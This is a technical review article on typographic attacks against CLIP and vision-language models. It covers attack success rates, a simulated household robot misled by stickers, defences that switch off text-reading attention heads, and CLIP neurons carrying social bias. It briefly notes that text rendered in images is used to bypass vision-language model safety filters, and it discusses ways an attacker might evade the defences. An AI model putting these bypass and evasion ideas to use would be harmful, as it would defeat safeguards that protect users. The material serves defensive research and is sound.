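Goh and colleagues attributed the attacks to multimodal neurons. On their account, a written word activates a neuron that also responds to the object the word names, and this raises the classifier's score for that object. A simpler explanation is that training on captions encourages the model to read text in images. If a photograph shows the name of a shop and the caption repeats it, reading the sign is an easier way to match the two than recognizing the shop.

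These explanations are compatible, because caption training may cause multimodal neurons to form. But they lead to different predictions. If the attack depends on a few neurons, disabling them should stop it. If it depends on how much CLIP has learned to read, models should be more vulnerable when their training captions often repeat the words in the images.

Image captions often repeat text that is visible in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* found text in 54.60% of the LAION images it examined. Around 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one visible word exactly, and larger words were more likely to be repeated. This is only indirect evidence about the original CLIP, which OpenAI trained on its own dataset.

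*SCAM* reports evidence that a model's training data affects its vulnerability to the attack. The OpenCLIP team had trained the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on several datasets, and these versions scored between 68.39% and 91.82% on the handwritten notes. The version trained on the CommonPool dataset scored 88.72%, while a version trained only on the CommonPool image-text pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models rated as good matches scored 71.15%.

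Westerhoff and colleagues took this as a sign that the filter passes on the vulnerability. This is plausibly because CLIP gives high scores to image-caption pairs whose caption repeats a word visible in the image, so the filter keeps many of them. However, filtering may also have produced a model that is better in general, including at reading text. The comparison does not separate these effects.

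Vision transformers with smaller patches were also generally more vulnerable. With the same training data, ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, scored 69.16%, compared with 74.68% for ViT-B/32. Smaller patches may preserve the shapes of letters better, so this too fits the idea that the attack depends on how well a model reads.

The main evidence that neurons play a role in the attacks is that the researchers chose "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking at neurons, and these texts then worked. Evidently the written word and the object activate some of the same parts of the network. But "$$$" probably affects many neurons besides the finance neuron (number 1330), and Goh and colleagues did not report repeating the attack with that neuron disabled. "$$$" was also the least successful of the four texts in their table, although the finance neuron is OpenAI's main illustration of how the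 attack works.

Caption training is therefore the better-supported explanation of why CLIP can read text in images and why some models are more vulnerable than others. Multimodal neurons help explain how a word can count as evidence for an object it does not name, but the 2021 experiments do not show that any particular neuron is necessary. Later work on the vision-transformer versions of CLIP has traced much of the effect of typographic attacks to a small number of attention heads.

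### What the prompt leaves open

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, objected in 2021 that the term "attack" suggests an elementary mistake. The photograph contains both an apple and the word "iPod". CLIP had to complete a caption such as "an image of" with a single ImageNet class, and the prompt did not specify whether to name the fruit or the word. Its image vector might represent an apple with a piece of paper reading "iPod", but the list of classes did not include that option.

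The writer Gwern Branwen replied with links to a Twitter thread and a video showing that better prompts greatly reduce the effect. Shah accepted them as evidence that CLIP represents the apple as well as the word. The demonstrations were informal, and they do not help a user whose application offers only a fixed list of class names.

The objection does not apply directly to the success rates that Goh and colleagues measured, because they used a linear probe, which has no prompt. A similar problem may still have arisen, because the probe learned to match activations to classes from ImageNet photographs. Written words presumably seldom contradict the object in those photographs, so training would have done little to reduce the words' influence on the probe's output. The activations could contain enough information to identify the chihuahua even though the probe classifies the image as "pizza".

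The prompt in the Stroop test mentioned the colour in which the word was written, so it did specify what to name, but CLIP still made many errors. This is less surprising given that CLIP does not follow instructions and only measures how well a whole text matches a whole image. A text that ends in "green" matches a picture of the word "green" quite well, whatever the rest of the sentence means. More careful wording can therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

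Vision-language models can answer explicit questions. Westerhoff and colleagues asked each model what entity the image depicts and gave it the object and the attack word as options. Smaller versions of LLaVA and Gemma 3 still lost between 39 and 59 percentage points of accuracy. An ambiguous prompt can hardly explain a drop that large.

The results for LLaVA do support another part of Shah's argument. All the LLaVA models in the study use OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 as their image encoder. When this encoder classified the photographs zero-shot, it chose the object for only 33.85% of them, while LLaVA with a 34-billion-parameter language model chose the object for 84.85%. Unless LLaVA's training changed the encoder substantially, its activations must contain much more information about the object than its zero-shot answers suggest.

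#### Do larger language models help?

Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that larger language models make these systems more robust, but scores did not rise steadily with size. LLaVA scored 58.43% with 7 billion parameters, 58.00% with 13 billion and 84.85% in its largest version. Gemma 3 scored 58.05% with 4 billion, 52.02% with 12 billion and 81.67% with 27 billion. The conclusion therefore depends on the largest model in each family. Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.01% with 90 billion parameters, and Westerhoff and colleagues acknowledged that size alone does not determine robustness.

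The larger models were more robust and also did better on tests of understanding text in images, so their robustness did not come from reading less. This fits the idea that a capable language model can use the question to decide whether the word or the object is relevant.

The researchers also suspected that LLaVA inherits its weakness from its image encoder. To test this, they replaced the encoder with one that had done better in *SCAM* and kept the language model and training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell. They described the experiment as preliminary and planned to retrain LLaVA with a range of encoders.

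A different solution is to give instructions to the image encoder itself. An ordinary CLIP encoder produces the same vector for an image whatever the user needs to know, but *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that can represent either the picture or the text in it, depending on the instruction. When the researchers placed a sticker with the wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet photographs, an instruction to ignore the text made the encoder more robust.

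### Tests of newer models and robots

GPT-4o lost less than 3 points in *SCAM* and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results do not cover their successors. The study used only English words and, for the large models, mostly one simple prompt. *SCAM* suggests that a wider range of prompts would give a more reliable measure.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on typographic attacks and other difficult images. One of their test sets, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels. SigLIP2, a successor to the SigLIP model in the table above, was the most robust overall. Jia and colleagues suggested that its training data might be the reason but did not test this.

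They also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to resist small changes to pixels. These "robust" versions reached only 31.6% accuracy on RTA-100, worse than standard CLIP. The result is consistent with Fort's experiments, in which a correct sticker gave no reliable protection against changes to pixels. Protection against one kind of attack evidently does not carry over to the other, and here the extra training seems to have made typographic attacks more effective.

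A model that could not read would do very well on tests of resistance to typographic attacks, but it would be useless for tasks such as reading road signs. *Read or ignore?*, a benchmark cited in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), therefore tests text recognition as well as resistance to these attacks. In related work, researchers use text rendered in images to bypass the safety filters of vision-language models.

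A wrong label can have physical consequences if a robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied this with a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it somewhere else. They placed stickers with the name of the requested object around the home. If CLIP matched a sticker to the request, the robot recorded the wrong object as its target on its internal map. The error stayed on the map after the sticker was out of view, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object.

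The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials. These were the only trials, out of 1,199, in which the researchers could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker, because the robot completes few of its tasks even without an attack. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 78%.

Iranmanesh and Liu also had to alter the robot, because its original object detector, DETIC, does not respond to written labels in the way CLIP does. They added CLIP and let it overrule DETIC whenever CLIP's match was strong enough. They argued that the altered robot represents a wider class of robots that rely on CLIP, and they confirmed the vulnerability in one such system, EmbCLIP, which only navigates. CHAI, an earlier study that they cite, tested physical robots. Its misleading signs succeeded more than 87% of the time against navigation systems built on large vision-language models,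 but CHAI had optimized both the wording and the appearance of the signs.

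## Where CLIP reads text, and how the reading can be switched off

Goh and colleagues did not test whether disabling the neurons they held responsible would stop typographic attacks. Researchers have since run this kind of experiment on the vision-transformer versions of CLIP, switching off attention heads instead of neurons. Switching off a small share of the heads restores much of the accuracy lost to misleading words and barely changes recognition of ordinary photographs.

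Researchers built the earliest defences without looking for the part of CLIP that reads. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, trained a matrix that projects CLIP's 512-number vectors onto 256 dimensions, keeping information about objects and discarding information about written words. This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, but lowered it from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, describe two others. PAINT (2022) trains CLIP further on artificial attack images and blends the new weights with the original ones. Defense-Prefix (2023) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns an artificial word to insert before each class name.

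### Finding the heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) began *Dyslexify* by testing at which layer information about written words appears. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer of five OpenCLIP models, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word.

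The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model. Both probes tended to improve after attention layers and get worse after the blocks of neurons between them. Hufe and colleagues therefore searched the attention heads for the source of the text information.

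To rank the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. A head's score is the sum, over all the photographs, of

(attention to text patches) / (attention to all patches)

where "attention" means the attention that the class token gives through that head. The formula leaves out the attention that the class token gives to itself. Suppose a head puts 0.6 on the class token, 0.3 on text patches and 0.1 on other patches. Its score for that image is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so a head can rank high even if it takes little from the image overall. Most heads showed no preference for text. The few with exceptionally high scores were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain them.

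Dyslexify then goes down the ranking and tries switching off one head at a time, by zeroing what the head adds to the class token. The head stays off only if this improves accuracy on photographs with misleading text and accuracy on ordinary photographs remains less than one percentage point below the original model's. The search ends when a head would break that limit or when more than ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

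| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy on attacked photographs | With Dyslexify | With the text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The largest gain was 22.06 points, for ViT-G, and no model lost more than 10.1% of its heads. Accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same 100 classes fell by at most 0.66 points. The search used only computer-printed text, but switching off the heads it found also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets made up largely of photographed objects with notes attached. Hufe and colleagues also trained Defense-Prefix for ViT-L. Dyslexify did better on two of the three sets, but on the third, the photographs that Materzyńska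 and colleagues collected, Defense-Prefix reached 82.8% and Dyslexify 60.6%.

A cruder defence, a program that finds and blurs text in an image, gave all five models higher accuracy on the printed words than Dyslexify did, with almost no effect on ordinary photographs. Hufe and colleagues replied that the program has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once, and that blurring reveals nothing about how CLIP works. Someone who only wants protection and has the computing power to spare might still prefer to blur the text.

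#### Turning the reading up and down

Switching a head off removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to text, so Hufe and colleagues also ran a finer test. In each selected head, they set α, the share of attention that the class token gives to itself, to a fixed value and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. For example, if the class token gives 0.6 to itself, 0.1 to one patch and 0.3 to another, setting α to 0.8 reduces the patches' shares to 0.05 and 0.15. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective.

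This is causal evidence that the selected heads carry information about text from the patches to the class token. It is weaker evidence that the heads recognize the words, because earlier layers may have recognized the letters and stored the result at the patches. The heads would then only copy that result to the class token.

#### A model for skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, by adding misleading labels to the images. On one melanoma dataset, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back up to 81.4%. Dyslexify also helped on three other datasets, with smaller gains of about 5 and 7 points on two of them.

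On three of the four datasets, the altered model was also slightly or moderately better at classifying images without added text. The experiment shows that a medical model can inherit the weakness from CLIP. The weakness's practical importance depends on whether anyone could place a misleading label in a patient's image, which the experiment did not address.

### Attending to text and passing it on

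*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Dyslexify's ranking of heads may reflect correlation, not causation, because a head can attend to a patch of text without passing on anything about the text. The paper also objects that Dyslexify's search requires labelled images, and argues that the search becomes less reliable in deeper networks.

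The objection applies to the ranking more than to the final choice of heads, because Dyslexify switches off a head only if that improves accuracy under attack. But if the ranking is poor, the search may stop after a run of useless heads, before it reaches the important ones.

Liu and colleagues instead examined each head's output. For every attention layer in the last fifth of the network, they trained a sparse dictionary with a separate set of features for each head. An ordinary dictionary is trained on all of a layer's heads together, so its features mix contributions from many heads. In one comparison, the head that contributed most to a feature supplied only 10% to 14% of it, too little to assign the feature to that head.

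They then scored the features in two ways. The Clarity Score is the average pairwise similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while one that responds to the words "Tamron" and "Tabor" scores low because the words appear on unrelated things. Liu and colleagues selected heads whose average score was unusually low for their layer.

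The text attribution score requires images with text added along one edge, so that the researchers know which patches contain it. For each patch, they calculated how much a feature's activation would rise if the head attended to that patch more:

a (g − b)

Here a is the attention the patch receives, g is how strongly its content activates the feature, and b is the attention-weighted average of g over all positions. They set negative results to zero, averaged the rest separately over text patches and other patches, and divided the text average by the sum of the two averages.

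The text attribution score can differ from Dyslexify's score for the same head. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a text patch with g = 1 and 0.2 to an object patch with g = 6. Then b = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. The text patch gets 0.8 × (1 − 2) = −0.8, which is set to zero, and the object patch gets 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8. The text attribution score is 0 because the feature depends on the object, while Dyslexify's score would be 0.8.

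In the heads they selected, Liu and colleagues moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, which corresponds to α = 1 in the earlier test. They also built a gated version that does this only when a head is unusually active. The gate compares the size of the head's contribution to the class token with the mean and standard deviation for images without text. If the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, the gate suppresses the head only when its contribution exceeds 12.

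#### How much better is it?

Liu and colleagues tested five CLIP models on four sets of attacked images. Three were the sets of mostly photographed notes that Hufe and colleagues had used. For the fourth, an image generator added wrong class names to ImageNet photographs as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of text. The table gives average accuracy over the five models:

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
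|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | not tested |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
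| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Text attribution score with gate | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of "up to 46.9%", which is in percentage points and comes from one model, ViT-H/14, on the Disentangling photographs. The new method also has its clearest lead over the published version of Dyslexify on that set. Its lead on RTA-100 is about two points at most, and Dyslexify is slightly ahead on PAINT. Even the lead on Disentangling is uncertain, because the methods were apparently not tested on exactly the same images. The percentages for individual models are consistent with 160 photographs for the new method and 180 for the earlier defences.

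On ViT-bigG/14, the largest model, selecting heads by the Clarity Score without the gate lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points, well above the loss of up to 1% that the paper's abstract mentions. With the gate, the loss was 0.4 points. But the researchers chose the gate's threshold by measuring accuracy on labelled attack images, so the gated version is not entirely label-free.

To test whether switching off almost any late heads would help, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets for each model, each with as many heads as the Clarity Score had selected. On average, the random sets changed accuracy on the generated text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, compared with gains of 12.8 to 23.3 for the selected heads. They also harmed performance on ordinary photographs far more. For ViT-bigG/14, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected one.

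#### Is the dictionary necessary?

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, by the same group, replaces the learned features with random directions in each head's output. It uses 16 times as many directions as the output has dimensions and averages the text attribution score over them. Finding the heads takes 1,280 images and less than a minute per model.

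The method averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 78.7% on the Disentangling photographs, compared with 67.0% and 67.6% for Dyslexify when it used the same small share of the ImageNet training images. These figures come from a separate set of tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the table above.

The paper compares the random directions to lottery tickets, a few of which happen to line up with a text feature. But the score averages over all the directions, so those few would hardly affect it. A simpler explanation is that a head that carries text shows it in most directions. Liu and colleagues' own comparison supports this, since ranking heads directly by attribution, without a dictionary, predicted the effect of suppressing each head slightly better than ranking them with learned features did.

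The dictionary matters more for the Clarity Score, which needs features that each belong to one head. With an ordinary shared dictionary, the correlation between the score's ranking of heads and their real effects fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14. CLIP's sensitivity to written words, which the score is meant to find, can also make the score fail. When many of the images used for scoring contain the same few words, CLIP gives those images similar vectors, and a text feature then appears to be a clear visual concept. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, avoided the problem.

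Joseph and colleagues worked with features instead of heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and suppressed the features related to typographic attacks. They reported better results than earlier defences, although Liu and colleagues describe the performance as comparable to Defense-Prefix's.

Their comparison of features with neurons is relevant to choosing which unit to study. They set individual features and neurons to high values and checked which words in a 5,000-word vocabulary became more likely. In a sample from one late layer, neurons gave control over about 50 words and features over about 550. Some individual neurons had effects as strong as those of features, but far fewer neurons did. Some of the difference arises because the dictionary contains many more features than the layer has neurons.

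### What this means for multimodal neurons

In 2021, Goh and colleagues explained the attacks by the multimodal neurons they examined in ResNets. The later experiments are only indirect evidence about that explanation, because they changed attention heads in vision transformers. RN50x4 uses attention only in its last step, so it has no series of late heads that researchers could switch off in the same way.

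In vision transformers, at least, information about written words reaches the class token by a path largely separate from the one for objects. Otherwise, switching off the text heads would have damaged object recognition much more. This is compatible with multimodal neurons, which could receive input from both paths and still respond to photographs after losing the text path. Researchers could test this by switching off the heads and checking whether neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name stop responding to the name, but none of these studies did so.

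Some of CLIP's reading, however, does not depend on concepts. When Materzyńska and colleagues gave CLIP's image encoder pictures of random letter strings, it found the matching string among 20,000 for 62% of them, compared with 76% for real words. A neuron for spiders or finance can't explain how CLIP recognizes a meaningless string. The heads also seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, because when Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text attribution score ranked the heads almost identically in ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.98, and similarly in ViT-H/14, with 0.79.

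Materzyńska and colleagues also found that CLIP's image encoder links written words with what they mean. Using only that encoder, they compared ImageNet photographs with pictures of the 1,000 class names. The closest name was correct for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When the names went through the text encoder instead, accuracy was 56.7%. The image encoder therefore represents a thing and its written name somewhat alike, as the 2021 account suggests, but this connection is much weaker than the one between a photograph and a caption.

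That difference suggests that multimodal neurons explain the 2021 measurements better than they explain the zero-shot attacks that Dyslexify and its successors defend against. In zero-shot classification, a picture of the word "pizza" can match the caption "pizza" because captions often repeat visible text, even if nothing in the image encoder connects the word with the food. The 2021 success rates came from a linear probe that was trained on photographs and never received captions. The written word could change that probe's answer only if it activated some of the same neurons as pictures of pizza.

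### A model that cannot read, and what remains exposed

Switching off the text heads also makes CLIP worse at tasks that require reading. Hufe and colleagues gave their altered models a standard word-recognition test, in which the model picks the right word for each picture from a list. With the shorter lists, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. They recommend the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading.

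Liu and colleagues left the problem of lost reading ability to future work. Their gate probably does little to prevent it. The gate protects accuracy on images without text, but a shop sign or a medicine label is likely to make the text heads fire strongly, and the gate would then suppress them.

Large vision-language models remain mostly unprotected. Dyslexify stops text information from reaching the class token, but a model such as LLaVA also receives the vectors for individual patches, which may still contain the text. Both methods from Liu's group therefore set the selected heads' output to zero at every position in the image encoders of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. The largest average gain for any model was 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy hardly changed for InternVL3.5, although the abstract of *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*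 describes the gains as substantial. Liu and colleagues also tried zeroing one random set of heads from the same layers of Gemma 3, which helped about as much on the easier questions as zeroing the selected heads.

An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to get around it. Liu and colleagues suggest that heavily distorted or very faint lettering might avoid the suppressed heads. Hufe and colleagues considered it infeasible to test attacks designed against Dyslexify, because written words can't be optimized by following a gradient the way pixels can. But an attacker could try many wordings, fonts and positions without a gradient and keep the ones that work.

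## CLIP neurons that carry social bias

Besides neurons for individual people, Goh and colleagues found CLIP neurons closely related to age, gender, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parenthood. CLIP represents race mostly through neurons for regions of the world.

### Region neurons

A region neuron responds to many signs of a place, including the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, clothing and wildlife, its prominent public figures, the faces of its most common ethnic group, and its script if that isn't the Latin alphabet. Many region neurons also respond to their region on a world map, even if the map has no labels. The response is strongest around distinctive stretches of coast, such as the Gulf of Guinea for Africa or the Cape York Peninsula for Australia. Neurons for small places such as New York may not respond to a world map.

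The regions these neurons respond to vary greatly in size. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, coniferous forest and the top third of the map, while another neuron covers only the West Coast of the United States. Every CLIP model examined had an Australia neuron, but some had none for the United Kingdom, and a Europe neuron seemed to cover it instead. The amount of training data about a place therefore doesn't fully explain whether it gets a neuron. Goh and colleagues suggested that places belonging to an obvious larger group are less likely to get their own neuron.

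To count region neurons, the researchers took the five written words that most activate each neuron and compared them with a list of place names, nationalities and currencies. In RN50x4, all five words were on the list for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. This strict count misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey" and a Germany neuron that responds to "volkswagen". The researchers therefore grouped neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated the share of region neurons in each group, which gave a total of about 4% of neurons, or roughly 100. A looser definition could double the figure, because many neurons have a region only as a secondary topic. For example, a neuron for entrepreneurship responds weakly to California on a map.

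### The East Africa neuron

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The researchers had feared that a model trained on English captions would have less detail than this, but it still represents Africa in much less detail than many Western countries. They estimate that about 4% of the model's region neurons are for Africa, which has about 15% of the world's people.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 400 images that excite or inhibit one of the three, the "East Africa" neuron. As with the Trump neuron, the activations were hidden during labelling. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national signs, such as internet domains, mobile phone companies and television networks. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images related to ethnicity. Goh and colleagues had not previously studied a neuron whose triggers changed so clearly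 between medium and strong activations.

They suggested that both kinds of image are evidence of a region. Ethnicity is weak evidence but visible in almost every photograph of a person, while flags are rare but strong evidence. Even if this is right, the neuron responds to ethnicity in most of the images that activate it. Someone who looked only at its top dataset examples on the Microscope would see mainly flags and names, and could miss this.

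The neuron's name is doubtful, because the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The researchers acknowledged that they lacked the cultural knowledge to explain how the three neurons differ. The mismatch shows how much a label depends on the knowledge of the person choosing it, but the finding about ethnicity doesn't depend on the name.

### The associations that troubled the researchers

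OpenAI named three neurons whose associations could harm people. The Middle East neuron (1895) is associated with terrorism, and the immigration neuron (395) responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared this to earlier photo-tagging incidents with other models, which it considered unacceptable.

Goh and colleagues found more such associations in the sums of neurons that CLIP uses to represent emotion words. The sum for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, the one for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT topics. A picture with Asian cultural content may therefore match a caption about feeling pressured slightly better, regardless of how the people in it feel. The researchers calculated these sums from text alone, so the sums do not show how much the effect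 matters for real photographs.

#### Comparing words across the whole layer

The neuron associated with terrorism responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", but also "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the rest of the layer distinguishes the two subjects, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activation vectors for pictures of words, after subtracting the average vector for 10,000 English words. The cosine similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52. Of the other words they compared with "Terrorist", only those containing "terror" scored higher.

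To see how much the subtraction matters, suppose a layer has three neurons. The first responds to the black text in every picture, and the other two respond to different topics. The average vector is (10, 1, 1). Word A has the vector (10, 2, 1), word B has (10, 1, 2) and word C has (10, 2, 2), so A shares a topic with C but not with B.

| Pair of words | Similarity of the original vectors | Similarity after subtracting the average |
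|---|---|---|
| A and B (no shared topic) | 0.990 | 0 |
| A and C (one shared topic) | 0.995 | 0.71 |

The original similarities are all close to 1 because the first neuron dominates every vector. Without the subtraction, Goh and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.98 between "Terrorism" and "Muslim", which is almost no evidence about how the two words are related.

The 0.52 shows that the association extends beyond one neuron, but it concerns pictures of words, not photographs of Muslims. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of association, since the two words appear together both in captions written to blame Muslims for terrorism and in captions written to object to such blame.

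### From a neuron to a biased decision

A neuron can respond to a group of people without linking the group to anything demeaning. CLIP's LGBT neuron responds to Pride flags, rainbows and the word "LGBT", and a similar neuron would help any model match a photograph of a Pride parade with its caption. Dataset examples and images of words are good evidence of what such a neuron responds to.

Neurons 1895 and 1257 support the more serious claim that CLIP represents a group together with something demeaning. OpenAI did not report how strongly neuron 1257 responds to each kind of image, or whether it also responds to other dark things. If it only detects dark colours, the association is less specific than it seems, but the neuron could still contribute to an offensive label.

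Finding either kind of neuron doesn't prove that the model's decisions are biased, because other neurons may reliably distinguish people from gorillas. CLIP could also treat a group unfairly without any neuron that reveals it, just as it recognizes San Francisco without a San Francisco neuron.

Goh and colleagues similarly called sensitive neurons a warning sign and thought that representing a sensitive topic explicitly might sometimes help. For example, CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. They also hoped that looking at neurons would reveal biases that few people think to test for. One neuron responds to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom", so CLIP might treat a person differently because a child's drawing hangs on the wall behind them.

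### What CLIP does with photographs of people

Testing for biased decisions requires looking at the model's answers. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, August 2021) reports such a test by researchers at OpenAI. They used 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age. The vision transformer ViT-L/14 had to assign each face to one of 21 classes. Fourteen were combinations of race and gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

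| FairFace category | Non-human class | Crime-related class |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP assigned Black faces to a non-human class far more often than faces of any other group, as one might have feared from neuron 1257. But it put Middle Eastern faces in a crime-related class less often than White faces, which one would not expect from neuron 1895. Neither result tests the neurons directly, because OpenAI described the neurons of RN50x4, a different version of CLIP from the one that classified the faces, and the list of classes did not include "terrorist".

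The table also shows why one measure of bias is not enough. The two columns add up to about 31% for Black faces, 30% for White faces and 32% for Indian faces, so CLIP gave these groups offensive labels at almost the same rate. But the kind of label differed, and few people would consider "thief" and "gorilla" equivalent. CLIP also chose a crime-related class for 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

These rates depend heavily on which classes the user provides. When Agarwal and colleagues added the class "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds placed in a crime-related or non-human class fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people over 70, it fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%. None of the original classes described a young person's age, so CLIP had assigned offensive labels to many young people when a harmless one would have fitted better.

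The cut-off for accepting a label also affects which biases appear. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they counted only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the most likely labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a cut-off of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer who tested only the top labels would miss these associations, which could still affect a search that ranks thousands of photographs.

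*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that FairFace's labels came from crowd workers and may reflect their stereotypes, and that the dataset allows only two genders and seven racial groups.

### How much comes from the training data

Radford and colleagues attributed CLIP's social biases to training pairs that were "unfiltered and uncurated". OpenAI's post on multimodal neurons instead calls the data a curated subset of the internet. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the researchers chose the search terms but did not remove prejudiced material from the results.

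The influence of the data is easier to measure with LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs that other groups have used to train models with CLIP's design. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used programs to find almost 200 million people in the dataset's images and label their perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The racial labels are uncertain because people also disagree about them. Agreement between the program and human annotators had a kappa of 0.638, close to the 0.654 between two humans.

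Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related or negative content more often than expected. Girrbach and colleagues then counted how often men and women appeared in images whose accompanying text contained particular terms. A linear fit to these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on the dataset. This is strong evidence that much of the bias comes from the data, although a correlation cannot show the effect of retraining the model on changed data.

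Training on more data does not by itself remove bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on LAION's larger set of two billion image-text pairs showed more bias and were more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. This differs from the pattern in OpenAI's audit, so results for one version of CLIP may not apply to another.

### Finding and editing the components

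Retraining CLIP on better data is expensive, so researchers have tried to find the parts that carry bias and change only those. Most of this work uses vision transformers and switches off attention heads, as Dyslexify does to stop CLIP from reading text in images.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, used artificial photographs of men and women in 177 occupations. For the occupations where CLIP was most biased, they compared the images it misclassified with those it classified correctly. Attention heads that mattered more in the errors were likely to carry information about gender, and they replaced the output of each of these heads with its average. They also asked GPT-4o to list visual differences between occupations, then strengthened the corresponding directions in the heads that help recognize occupations.

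The table gives the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women, in percentage points, for three OpenCLIP models:

| Model | Ten worst occupations, before | After | All tested occupations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0 | 10.0 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 67.7 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 10.1 |

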